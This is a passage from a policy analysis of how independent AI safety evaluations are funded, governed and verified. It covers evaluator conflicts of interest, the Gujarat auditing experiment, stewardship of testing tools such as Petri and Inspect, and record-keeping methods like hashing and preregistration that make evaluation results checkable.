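Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may do the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator reviewing controls it helped design. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, and independent reviews of the assessors' work. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such requirements, but her description of the gap matches the terms the companies have announced.

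Signatories are filling the gap with their own definitions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. It is also a business partner of Anthropic, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year plan to help large businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is so big that losing this business would barely affect it, so it may well pass a test based on dependence. It would have more difficulty passing a test based on whether the evaluator had other significant business with the developer.

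### AEF-1 and its critics

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its first condition is that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. The letter also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose their methods and the access they received. Of the texts discussed here, it has the plainest rule against evaluators doing other business with the companies they evaluate, but it is only a recommendation, and it doesn't say how much business is significant.

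In December 2025, the Forum also published a more detailed standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. AEF-1 therefore bans such control but leaves readers to judge most other ties.

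In late November 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* attacked the Forum's claim to independence. He mapped the connections between its members, AI companies and charities, and argued that many of the same people appear on all sides. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. He applied a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: would a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less if the evaluator published every potential conflict in full? He suggested imagining the same structure with oil companies and a charity that funded their environmental inspectors.

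Bak-Coleman shows that these ties exist but doesn't try to show that any of them affected an evaluation's result. He also used AI extensively to build the map and asked readers to report errors, so individual links need checking. But METR's test is about trust, and an evaluator can fail it without having biased a result. Finding other funders is the harder problem. If evaluators were disqualified for taking money from any donor with a stake in an AI company, many of the nonprofits would lose much of their funding, and some might turn to the developers to replace it.

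People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and published a second post on 3 December. That post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the standard has several loopholes.

One weakness is a checklist question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. It misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about the previous 48 months. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman appears to have learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures. Section 2.4 would arguably have required METR to disclose them anyway, since talks about a job are plainly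 a potential conflict. The fault is more in the checklist than in the standard, but an evaluator who wanted to hide such talks could still truthfully answer "No" to the question.

A second loophole concerns competitors. Section 2.2 stops OpenAI from controlling its own evaluator, but it would let Anthropic control it. An evaluator controlled by a rival might be too harsh, or too lenient in the hope that the rival will get similar treatment. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Article 31(4) of the EU's AI Act is stricter because it requires independence from competitors as well, so disclosing a competitor's control would not be enough.

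Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 can't deal with the prospect of future access. Adding another question would easily fix the first problem. The second is much harder to fix because almost every evaluator wants the developer to invite it back, so disclosing this wouldn't help readers decide which evaluators to trust.

Neither side of this argument has paid much attention to software. Closing every loophole on Bak-Coleman's list wouldn't stop evaluators from sharing any blind spots in Petri's default settings. The issue also affects the Forum itself. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and it also makes Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. If Transluce sold Docent to a developer it was assessing, the sale would conflict with the September letter,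 while AEF-1 would probably require only disclosure.

### Four arrangements under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to four arrangements: a developer that uses its own documentation tool, a software vendor that refers clients to auditors, an auditor that sells its clients documentation software, and a tool maintained by a neutral steward. A neutral steward is a body that is neither assessed with the tool nor paid according to its results. "Unaddressed" means that the cited clause doesn't cover the arrangement, so in practice it can go ahead. Entries marked "probably" are interpretations of general wording that no court or regulator has tested.

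| Rule | Developer's own tool | Vendor that refers clients to auditors | Auditor that sells the client documentation software | Tool under a neutral steward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, annual audit | Unaddressed, 10(d) | Unaddressed, 10(d) | Unaddressed unless a sale is a "financial interest", 10(d) | Unaddressed, 10(d) |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Unaddressed, 4(c) | Unaddressed, 4(c) | Unaddressed unless a sale is a "financial interest", 4(c) | Unaddressed, 4(c) |
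| FRONTIER Act, verification organisations | Allowed for an assessor to use if the official approves its plan, 3(c)(2)(A) | Unaddressed; left to future rules on conflicts, 3(c)(1) | Probably barred, 3(c)(2)(B) | Allowed if the official approves the plan, 3(c)(2)(A) |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Allowed, but the body must run its own tests if dissatisfied, Annex VII | Unaddressed, Article 31(4) and (5) | Probably barred, Article 31(5) | Unaddressed, Article 31 |
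| EU Code of Practice | Allowed alongside outside evaluation, Appendix 3.5 | Unaddressed, Appendix 3.5 | Unaddressed, Appendix 3.5 | Unaddressed, Appendix 3.5 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 with ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Unaddressed, 5.2 | Allowed if the certifier controls the threat to impartiality, 5.2.3; joint marketing with a consultancy barred, 5.2.9 | Probably barred if the software drafts policies or procedures, 5.2.5 | Unaddressed, 5.2 |
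| White House accord | Unaddressed in the pledge on outside assessment | Unaddressed in the same pledge | Unaddressed in the same pledge | Unaddressed in the same pledge |
| AEF-1 | Unaddressed, 2.2 | Allowed, with disclosure of any conflict, 2.4 | Allowed with disclosure, 2.4, unless the sales give the developer financial control, 2.2 | Unaddressed, 2.2 |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Unaddressed, condition 1 | Unaddressed, condition 1 | Barred if the business is "significant", condition 1 | Unaddressed, condition 1 |

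## Ways to separate ownership, payment and choice of tools

A developer that chooses its assessor, pays the assessor and supplies the test software has three kinds of influence over the assessment. Lawmakers could remove any one of them without changing the others. An assessor with a guaranteed fee may still be lenient if the developer decides whether to hire it again, and faulty software can lead an assessor to the wrong conclusion even if the developer neither chose nor paid it. The strongest evidence that separation can work comes from a field experiment on polluting factories in India.

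### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even with these safeguards, the plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

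Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the audit results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. At the price plants paid, auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

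Working with the regulator, the researchers tried a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, of which a random half followed new rules with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
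- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The colleges audited only the most polluting class of plants, so they weren't competing for work with the auditors they checked.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how their readings compared with the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

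To assess the old system, the researchers also commissioned repeat checks at a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors, without telling the auditors. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very clean results would have.

Under the new rules, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. Nine firms worked under both sets of rules in 2009, and 15 did in 2010. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied than at their other plants, so the fall wasn't due to the new rules attracting more honest firms.

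The researchers also found that pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move an average plant to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Those plants had good reason to worry about an honest audit. The regulator could fine them, close them or have their electricity cut off, and it kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The state AI laws set no such limit, so more truthful documents wouldn't necessarily lead to safer models. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix what the testers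 find. An independent audit can also cover too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't establish how much each contributed, although some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could undo a higher fee with a side payment if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat checks would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the work. A lawmaker who copied only the central pool therefore couldn't expect anything like an 80% fall in false reports.

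The repeat checks would also need some redesign for AI. If an auditor invents the readings at ten plants, and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the probability that at least one gets checked is

$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

An auditor whose only client is one large AI developer would go unchecked four years out of five. Repeating a sample of the tests in every assessment would be better than repeating every test in a sample of assessments. Linking pay to accuracy would be harder still. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large difference usually meant someone had got it wrong. But two honest AI testers can get different results because they used different judge models or the developer updated the model between tests.

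The experiment also left open how to pay for such a system permanently. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. The scheme lasted two years, which may have been too short for plants and their assigned auditors to find ways around it. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Who else could pay

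Research on supply chains also suggests that who pays for an audit affects what auditors report. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply other companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer paid. They also reported fewer when they had audited the factory before. Payers were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. For example, buyers may have been more willing to pay for audits of factories they already suspected.

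For an AI model, the buyer might be a bank or hospital that plans to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists payment by business customers as one of several options. The table compares those options with donations.

| Who pays | Who would probably choose the assessor | Conflict it removes | Conflict that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's insurer | The insurer | The assessor no longer has to please the developer | The insurer wants to keep the developer as a customer, and bears losses only up to the policy limit | Higher premiums |
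| A pool run by the regulator | The regulator | The developer controls neither the fee nor the choice | The government has its own priorities | Public staff, and time to make appointments |
| A levy on all developers | An industry body or an independent one | No assessor depends on one developer's fee | Developers may control the body that spends the money | A charge on every developer, including careful ones |
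| Business customers | The customers, alone or as a group | The people relying on the report pay for it | Customers care more about their own risks than about the public's | Duplicate assessments, or a wait for someone else to pay |
| Donors | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | The evaluator needs no fee from the developer | Donors may have views or investments of their own | Funding that can stop |

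Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers, because both have more reason than a developer to want an accurate answer. But they don't recommend any of the options yet, since there is little evidence on how well the options work. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few exceptions they cite.

Insurers have a strong reason to measure risk accurately, but only for the losses they cover. Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover, and there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is $5 million, while the expected damage to everyone is $100 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend $20 million on an assessment, even one that made the accident impossible. It could also decline to cover AI at all. Insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks, and Brundage and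 colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

A levy of 0.1% of revenue could raise a lot of money without costing any developer much. If the developers' combined revenue were £100 billion a year, it would raise £100 million, compared with the UK AI Security Institute's budget of about £66 million a year, one of the largest in this field. Somebody would still have to decide who gets the money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried one solution when it set up a fund for new tests of dangerous capabilities. According to its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the outside Meridian Institute (not Meridian Labs, which maintains Petri) would run the fund with advice from independent experts. This keeps companies out of decisions about individual grants, though a company that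 dislikes the results can stop contributing.

Donations have paid for a good deal of AI evaluation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, part of a $38 million package for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. A grant of that size lets an evaluator turn down developers' fees for several years. It also makes the evaluator depend on a few large donors, whose investments in AI companies Bak-Coleman criticises.

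None of these payment arrangements gives an evaluator a right to see unreleased models, so even an evaluator that a regulator pays well might soften its criticism to keep its access. Payment reform would therefore work much better with a legal right of access, such as the one Illinois gives its auditors.

### Choosing from a small pool

Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because the sample included 42 audit firms in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the scheme than it needed. AI has far fewer specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced models. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, has roughly 15 to 20 staff.

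Assigning evaluators at random could still help when the pool is small. If one of three evaluators is lenient, a developer that chooses for itself can pick the lenient one every time, but a random draw would select that one only a third of the time. The drawback is that if only two of the three understand biological weapons, a random draw would send a third of the biology work to the one who doesn't.

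*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests appointing assessors from a pool according to their expertise. The developer still couldn't choose its assessor, just as securities issuers couldn't have chosen their credit rating agency under the assignment board that the US Senate approved in 2010. The drawback is that an official has to judge who is competent, and developers and evaluators will both try to influence that judgement.

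Stein and colleagues would also give some of the work to the government. They studied nine auditing systems in high-risk US industries and found that public bodies did more of the work when the possible harm was serious and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audits and in collecting and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the firms. By this logic, a public body should run the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and private firms could handle security audits and tests that only send prompts to a model.

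Having public employees do this work would keep the most sensitive information away from companies that might want to sell something to the developer. But a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of them, and they would be hard to recruit because AI companies want the same people. Stein and colleagues propose paying for the work with a mix of taxes and industry fees. They didn't measure whether the nine systems they studied were effective, so their study describes how governments usually divide the work but doesn't prove that this division is good.

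Developers can reasonably object that an appointment system would slow them down. Outside assessors often get only days with a new model, and rarely more than a few weeks. If a regulator took a month to appoint an assessor for each release, the developer would have to delay the release or publish without the assessment. Gujarat avoided this problem by assigning auditors at the start of each year. An AI regulator could do the same, which would also give the assessor time to learn the developer's systems before a new model arrived. Long appointments carry a risk, because the supply-chain audits suggest that auditors report fewer problems at places they have visited before. A term of two or three years might be a sensible compromise, but there are so few evaluators that frequent rotation would soon return the first assessor to the same developer.

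### Selling both the tool and the assessment

US financial reforms have mostly not changed who chooses and pays auditors. In 2002 three former SEC chairmen supported a rule that would have forced companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt it. The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts instead restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they assess. Lawmakers could place similar restrictions on firms that assess AI companies, or they could let these firms sell other services to the companies they assess and require disclosure or internal separation between the two businesses.

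Disclosure is the easiest option. An evaluator that sold a developer the software used to write the developer's system card can say so in one sentence of its report. But readers can't calculate how much to discount the findings, and they may have no other assessment to use. A disclosure that gives the size of the contract, the name of the product, and which figures in the system card came from it is much more useful than "We have a commercial relationship with the developer."

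An internal wall separates the people who sell the software from the people who assess the developer, by giving them different managers and not tying the assessors' bonuses to software sales. This reduces direct pressure, but the same owners still profit from both businesses, and the assessors know it. Someone also has to enforce the wall, and enforcement can fail. After a partner changed the description of a project that looked prohibited, PwC's independence reviewers approved it. Even a perfect wall doesn't prevent self-review. If the assessors score the raw log with the same code that the software team sold to the developer, they will repeat its mistakes.

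Banning assessors from selling both assessments and tools to the same developer removes the sales income that could influence them, and mostly removes self-review too. The main drawback is that a developer may lose access to one of the few organisations with a rare skill, such as testing AI models for biological weapons risks. Software for drafting documents and tracking risks is available from many vendors, so developers would lose little if they couldn't buy it from their assessor. Lawmakers could ban assessors from selling that software to developers they assess but let them sell specialised tests, if the assessor discloses the sale and someone else does the scoring.

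A ban would also need to cover a set period before and after the assessment. Otherwise, an evaluator could finish its report in June and sign a software contract in July. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, and similar periods could apply to contracts.

A ban on sales would not cover an evaluator that gives its software away. Such an evaluator has a much smaller financial conflict, but may still be reluctant to report faults in its own tool. Several of the most widely used AI testing tools are already free and come from organisations that also test models.

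### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

In May 2026, two months after OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, Anthropic handed the development of Petri to Meridian Labs. Anthropic said this would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. It compared the decision with its earlier donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the Linux Foundation.

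The comparison with connection standards is imperfect because a biased test is harder to detect. A company whose products stopped working under a new version of a standard would notice quickly, but one whose models scored slightly worse on a new version of a test might never find out that the test favoured a competitor.

Since the transfer, Anthropic no longer has the final say over Petri's standard scenarios, scoring dimensions and default settings, which affect every user who doesn't change them. Anthropic still uses its own copy of Petri to assess its models, and can still write private scenarios. It can also still decide which results to publish, because a neutral steward can offer a fair test but can't make a developer report every result.

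Some of Anthropic's design choices will also last for a while. Petri began in a research fellowship programme that Anthropic runs. Petri 3.0, the version released with the transfer, works with Bloom, another open-source Anthropic tool that examines particular behaviours in more depth. An add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by using a model's real standing instructions and surrounding software. For an unreleased model, an outside evaluator would usually have to get these from the developer. But Petri 3.0 separates the auditor model from the target, so evaluators can change either one more easily and have less reason to keep Anthropic's original setup.

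Whether Meridian Labs counts as a neutral steward depends largely on who funds and governs it. Anthropic's announcement names no funders or board members and doesn't specify whether Anthropic will help pay for maintenance. A reader would want to know what share of the nonprofit's income comes from any one developer, who can dismiss its director, and whether Anthropic kept any rights over Petri's name or code. If one company supplied most of the budget, it could influence Petri without owning it, just by telling the staff that it was reconsidering its support.

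J.J. Allaire, a founder of Meridian Labs, created Inspect, the testing framework Petri runs on. He had previously worked on RStudio and Quarto, two popular open-source tools, according to OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024). That experience matters because a neglected tool can do as much harm as a biased one. Meridian Labs was also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, along with METR and Transluce. Meridian should therefore hear quickly when Petri causes problems for evaluators, but it also has close professional ties to the people best placed to criticise it.

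Meridian Labs also evaluates models with Petri, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8. If it found a bug that had made earlier models look safer than they were, it would have to correct its own published findings as well as its software. It could reduce this conflict of interest by letting other organisations run the assessments, or by having an outside group approve changes to the scoring instructions.

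### Tools built by governments

A government can build a tool with tax money and give it away. The UK AI Security Institute did this with Inspect, which has the same permissive MIT licence as Promptfoo. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of test prompts and target answers, a solver that puts the prompts to the model, and a scorer that grades the results. Users can replace any of the three and keep the detailed logs that Inspect produces. No developer or software vendor owns Inspect, so the institute has no product sales to protect.

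Many organisations have adopted Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. METR built its own testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research tried it for three months, then retired its in-house framework because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". That is a large saving of time for a company with fewer than 20 staff, and it shows how a public tool can help a small number of experts do more.

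Apollo, METR, the UK government and Petri's users now share one framework, Inspect. If Inspect mishandled runs that timed out, all of them could report rates that were too low, and comparing their results wouldn't reveal the error. The risk is smaller for scenarios and scoring rules, because each organisation can write its own. Inspect also has hundreds of contributors, so someone is more likely to find a bug in it than in a private tool used by one company. But contributors mostly look at the parts they use, and Apollo's old framework no longer serves as an independent check.

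Government funding isn't always generous or stable. The team that maintains the collection of ready-made tests appealed for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund. It expected £53,000 from the institute for three months, enough to pay for perhaps two or three engineers, and its contract was worth less than before because the total now had to include a 20% sales tax. The team said the work was difficult because research code is often poor and many tests need secure, isolated computers. A developer could easily spend far more on its own testing software.

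A state also has its own interests. Brundage and colleagues observe that governments often specialise in the AI risks that match their national priorities. A government concerned about hacking and biological weapons may build excellent tests for those and neglect discrimination in hiring. It may also want to attract AI companies or use their models in its own departments. A new minister can change the institute's priorities. An open licence limits the damage, because others can keep using and improving the software if the government loses interest. The licence doesn't help with classified tests, whose results the public would have to take on trust.

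Singapore's AI Verify is closer to a complete documentation tool. It combines technical tests of qualities such as fairness and robustness with questions about a company's processes, and produces a report. The government developed it and in 2023 moved it to a foundation whose leading members include Google, Microsoft and IBM. The companies bring money, engineers and knowledge of how businesses use AI. They also sell systems that customers could test with AI Verify, so the move removed some of the risk of state influence but added a risk of industry influence. A foundation could limit industry influence by giving companies seats on a technical committee but no vote on scoring rules that affect their own products.

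Governments that don't trust one another may also refuse to share a tool. A Chinese developer might hesitate to run software maintained by the British government on an unreleased model, even if it could read all the code. A steward outside any government could be more widely acceptable, but it would need another source of money.

### The industry's own standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test advanced models. He based the proposal on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the idea over the summer, and on 15 September OpenAI confirmed that they were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier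 AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised the president against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

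The planned authority would differ greatly from FINRA, which the SEC supervises and which most brokers must join before they can deal with the public. It would have no government supervisor, and the companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules. A developer that disliked a finding might be able to ignore it or leave.

The fullest description of the plan is in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also run tests itself, or how it would share that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models.

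The members of an industry body know how their models work and could agree on a test format in weeks, whereas a legislature might need years. If one company alone adopted a strict way of counting failed runs, its models would look worse than its rivals', but if all three adopted it through the industry body, none would be at a disadvantage. The same coordination would also allow them to keep a lenient rule that suits them.

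Accreditation would give the companies the most influence over the evidence. Each company would no longer choose its own favourite auditor, but together they could decide which auditors were eligible. An accreditation rule might require auditors to have experience with particular software, or to accept limits on what they publish, and either requirement could exclude a critic without naming them. The authority could avoid this by giving the final decision on auditors to people with no ties to its members.

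Such people are hard to find. The list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing centre, though the companies hadn't yet approached everyone on it. Both know the subject well, but METR might need accreditation from the authority that Barnes would advise, and the authority would set standards for OpenAI, which Christiano's foundation oversees.

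Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face the first round of assessments, but these competitors worry that they might later have to meet standards they didn't help write. Some people in the industry also fear that the rules will become a barrier to smaller developers. A large company can easily afford $5 million of required testing per model, but a small one may have to give up the release.

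Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find serious faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but they also have a reason to exaggerate. Companies that test each other repeatedly might also learn to go easy on each other. Each would have to show an unreleased model to its closest competitors, so a third party would probably need to hold the models and logs. That third party would face the same questions as Meridian Labs about its funding, board and software.

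## Ways to check a document without trusting the tool

An auditor who doesn't trust a documentation tool, or its owner, can still check the documents it produces. Most of the methods are ordinary record-keeping and sampling, which auditors could start using now. Two newer methods, protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, can confirm a test result without showing the auditor the model, but most demonstrations so far have used small models.

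### A rule from aviation

Aircraft makers use software tools to write and test flight software, so a faulty tool could leave an error in it. DO-330, a standard from 2011, describes how to "qualify" such a tool, which means showing that it works. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-330 as one way to meet its requirements (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

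The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a company must qualify a tool if the tool replaces, shortens or automates a required process and nobody independently verifies its output. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, usually doesn't need qualifying because engineers test the finished program. A tool that generates code from diagrams needs qualifying if nobody compares the code with the diagrams. The same rule applies to tools a company writes for itself.

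Qualification has five levels. The strictest has 76 objectives and covers tools that could put an error into the most critical software. Most tools fall under the lightest level, which has 14 objectives, because they can miss an error but can't create one. At that level, the company can treat the tool as a black box and doesn't have to show how it was built.

According to the software company AdaCore, DO-330 is a standalone document so that other industries can use it too. Suppose an AI developer uses a judge model to score 1,000 transcripts. If people also read and score all 1,000, the judge needs no qualification. If nobody does, the developer would first have to show that the judge works. It could write down what the judge is for and test it on transcripts whose correct scores are known, including difficult ones such as unfinished answers and refusals that mention bombs. An empty transcript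 in that set would have exposed the fault in Slater and colleagues' experiment, where a failed audit counted as good behaviour. The developer would also have to recheck the tool after changing the judge model.

The lightest level is probably too light for a judge model. When an aviation test tool misses an error, the aircraft's software is no worse than before, but a judge model's mistakes go straight into the published figure. According to another paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a company at the four stricter levels must also qualify any tool it uses to build or check the first tool, unless someone verifies the second tool's output. Under that rule, a developer that used one AI model to validate another would have to qualify both.

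Qualification applies to a particular use. A judge that scores short chat answers well may do badly on a six-hour coding session, so a vendor couldn't qualify its tool once for every customer. Qualification guards mainly against mistakes. A developer can still get a misleading result from a perfect tool by giving it an incomplete log.

### Sealing the raw log

Every later check depends on the raw log, so the developer needs a way to show that it hasn't changed since testing. The developer can do this by running the log through a hash function at the time of testing. NIST's *Hash Functions* explains that a hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the file contains one sentence or a million transcripts. Changing a single score in the log gives a completely different digest, and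 nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. Comparing digests therefore shows whether a file has changed, a use Dang describes in *Secure Hash Standard*.

The developer would deposit the digest with an outside body as soon as the test ended. A year later, an auditor could calculate the digest of the log that the developer produced and compare it with the deposited one. The digest reveals almost nothing about the log's contents, so this works even where the developer can stop the auditor from copying the log, as in Illinois.

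An outside body, such as a commercial timestamping service or a neutral steward, needs to hold the digests. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if a company keeps its own append-only log, which accepts new entries but no deletions, readers still have to trust the company. Someone inside could edit the transcripts, recalculate every digest, and leave a log that looks consistent.

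A refinement called a Merkle tree lets the auditor check part of a log. The developer hashes each of 1,000 transcripts, then hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one digest remains. That final digest is the only one it has to lodge. To prove that a particular transcript belongs to the log, the developer supplies the transcript and about ten other digests, since

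$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

and the auditor recalculates the path to the top. The other 999 transcripts can stay private. Browsers' security already depends partly on this method, because Certificate Transparency uses it to record website certificates. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies it to AI agents, sealing the record of each session with a digital signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log.

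A digest proves only that nobody has changed the log since the developer lodged the digest, so a developer that waits a week has that week to edit the log. The testing software can close most of this gap by lodging a digest automatically after each run and including the previous digest in the next one, so that nobody can later remove a run from the middle. Someone also has to keep the log, because a digest can't restore a deleted file. The developer could deposit an encrypted copy with the outside body and keep the key, with a legal duty to give the key to an auditor.

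### Registering tests in advance

A sealed log doesn't show whether other logs are missing, so a developer could run a test five times, seal all five logs, and show the auditor only the best one. Advance registration lets the auditor spot missing results. Before testing, the developer files a dated plan that lists the tests, the number of attempts, the judge model, the definition of harm and the rule for unfinished runs.

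The developer in the earlier example got its 2.2% rate by dropping 100 unfinished runs. If it had registered 1,000 attempts, anyone could see that the published rate covered only 900. If it had also registered a rule to count unfinished runs, it would have had to report 3% or explain why it changed the rule.

Medical researchers have registered trials for years, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes the practice as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Two proposed reporting standards would encourage it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests for chemical and biological risks, requires a developer to at least state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered that interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies to an earlier stage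 and covers whether the people who built a test registered its design, including the criteria for leaving tasks out, before they finished the test.

A developer may have good reasons not to publish a plan for weapons tests. It can publish the plan's digest instead and show the plan to the auditor later. But the developer could then register ten different plans and reveal only the one that matched the results. To prevent this, the registry would need to number each developer's plans, and the auditor would need to see all of them.

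Registration suits fixed tests better than adaptive ones, because nobody can list an adaptive test's prompts beforehand. But a developer can still register how many testers will take part in an adaptive test, how long they will have, and when they will stop. Plans also have to allow for changes, because software breaks and some tests turn out to be flawed. A dated note explaining a change lets readers judge whether it was reasonable.

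If nobody registered the choices, the developer or auditor can calculate the result under every defensible combination of them, a method called specification curve analysis. *Safety Under Scaffolding* does this for 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers, and for 384 in a separate analysis. The choice of scoring method could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it. For the hypothetical developer, this method would show the full range from 2.0% to 12%, not just the 2.2%.

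### Rescoring a random sample

With a sealed and complete log, an auditor can repeat the scoring on a random sample. Suppose someone altered 2% of the scores. The probability that 150 randomly chosen transcripts include at least one altered score is

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$$

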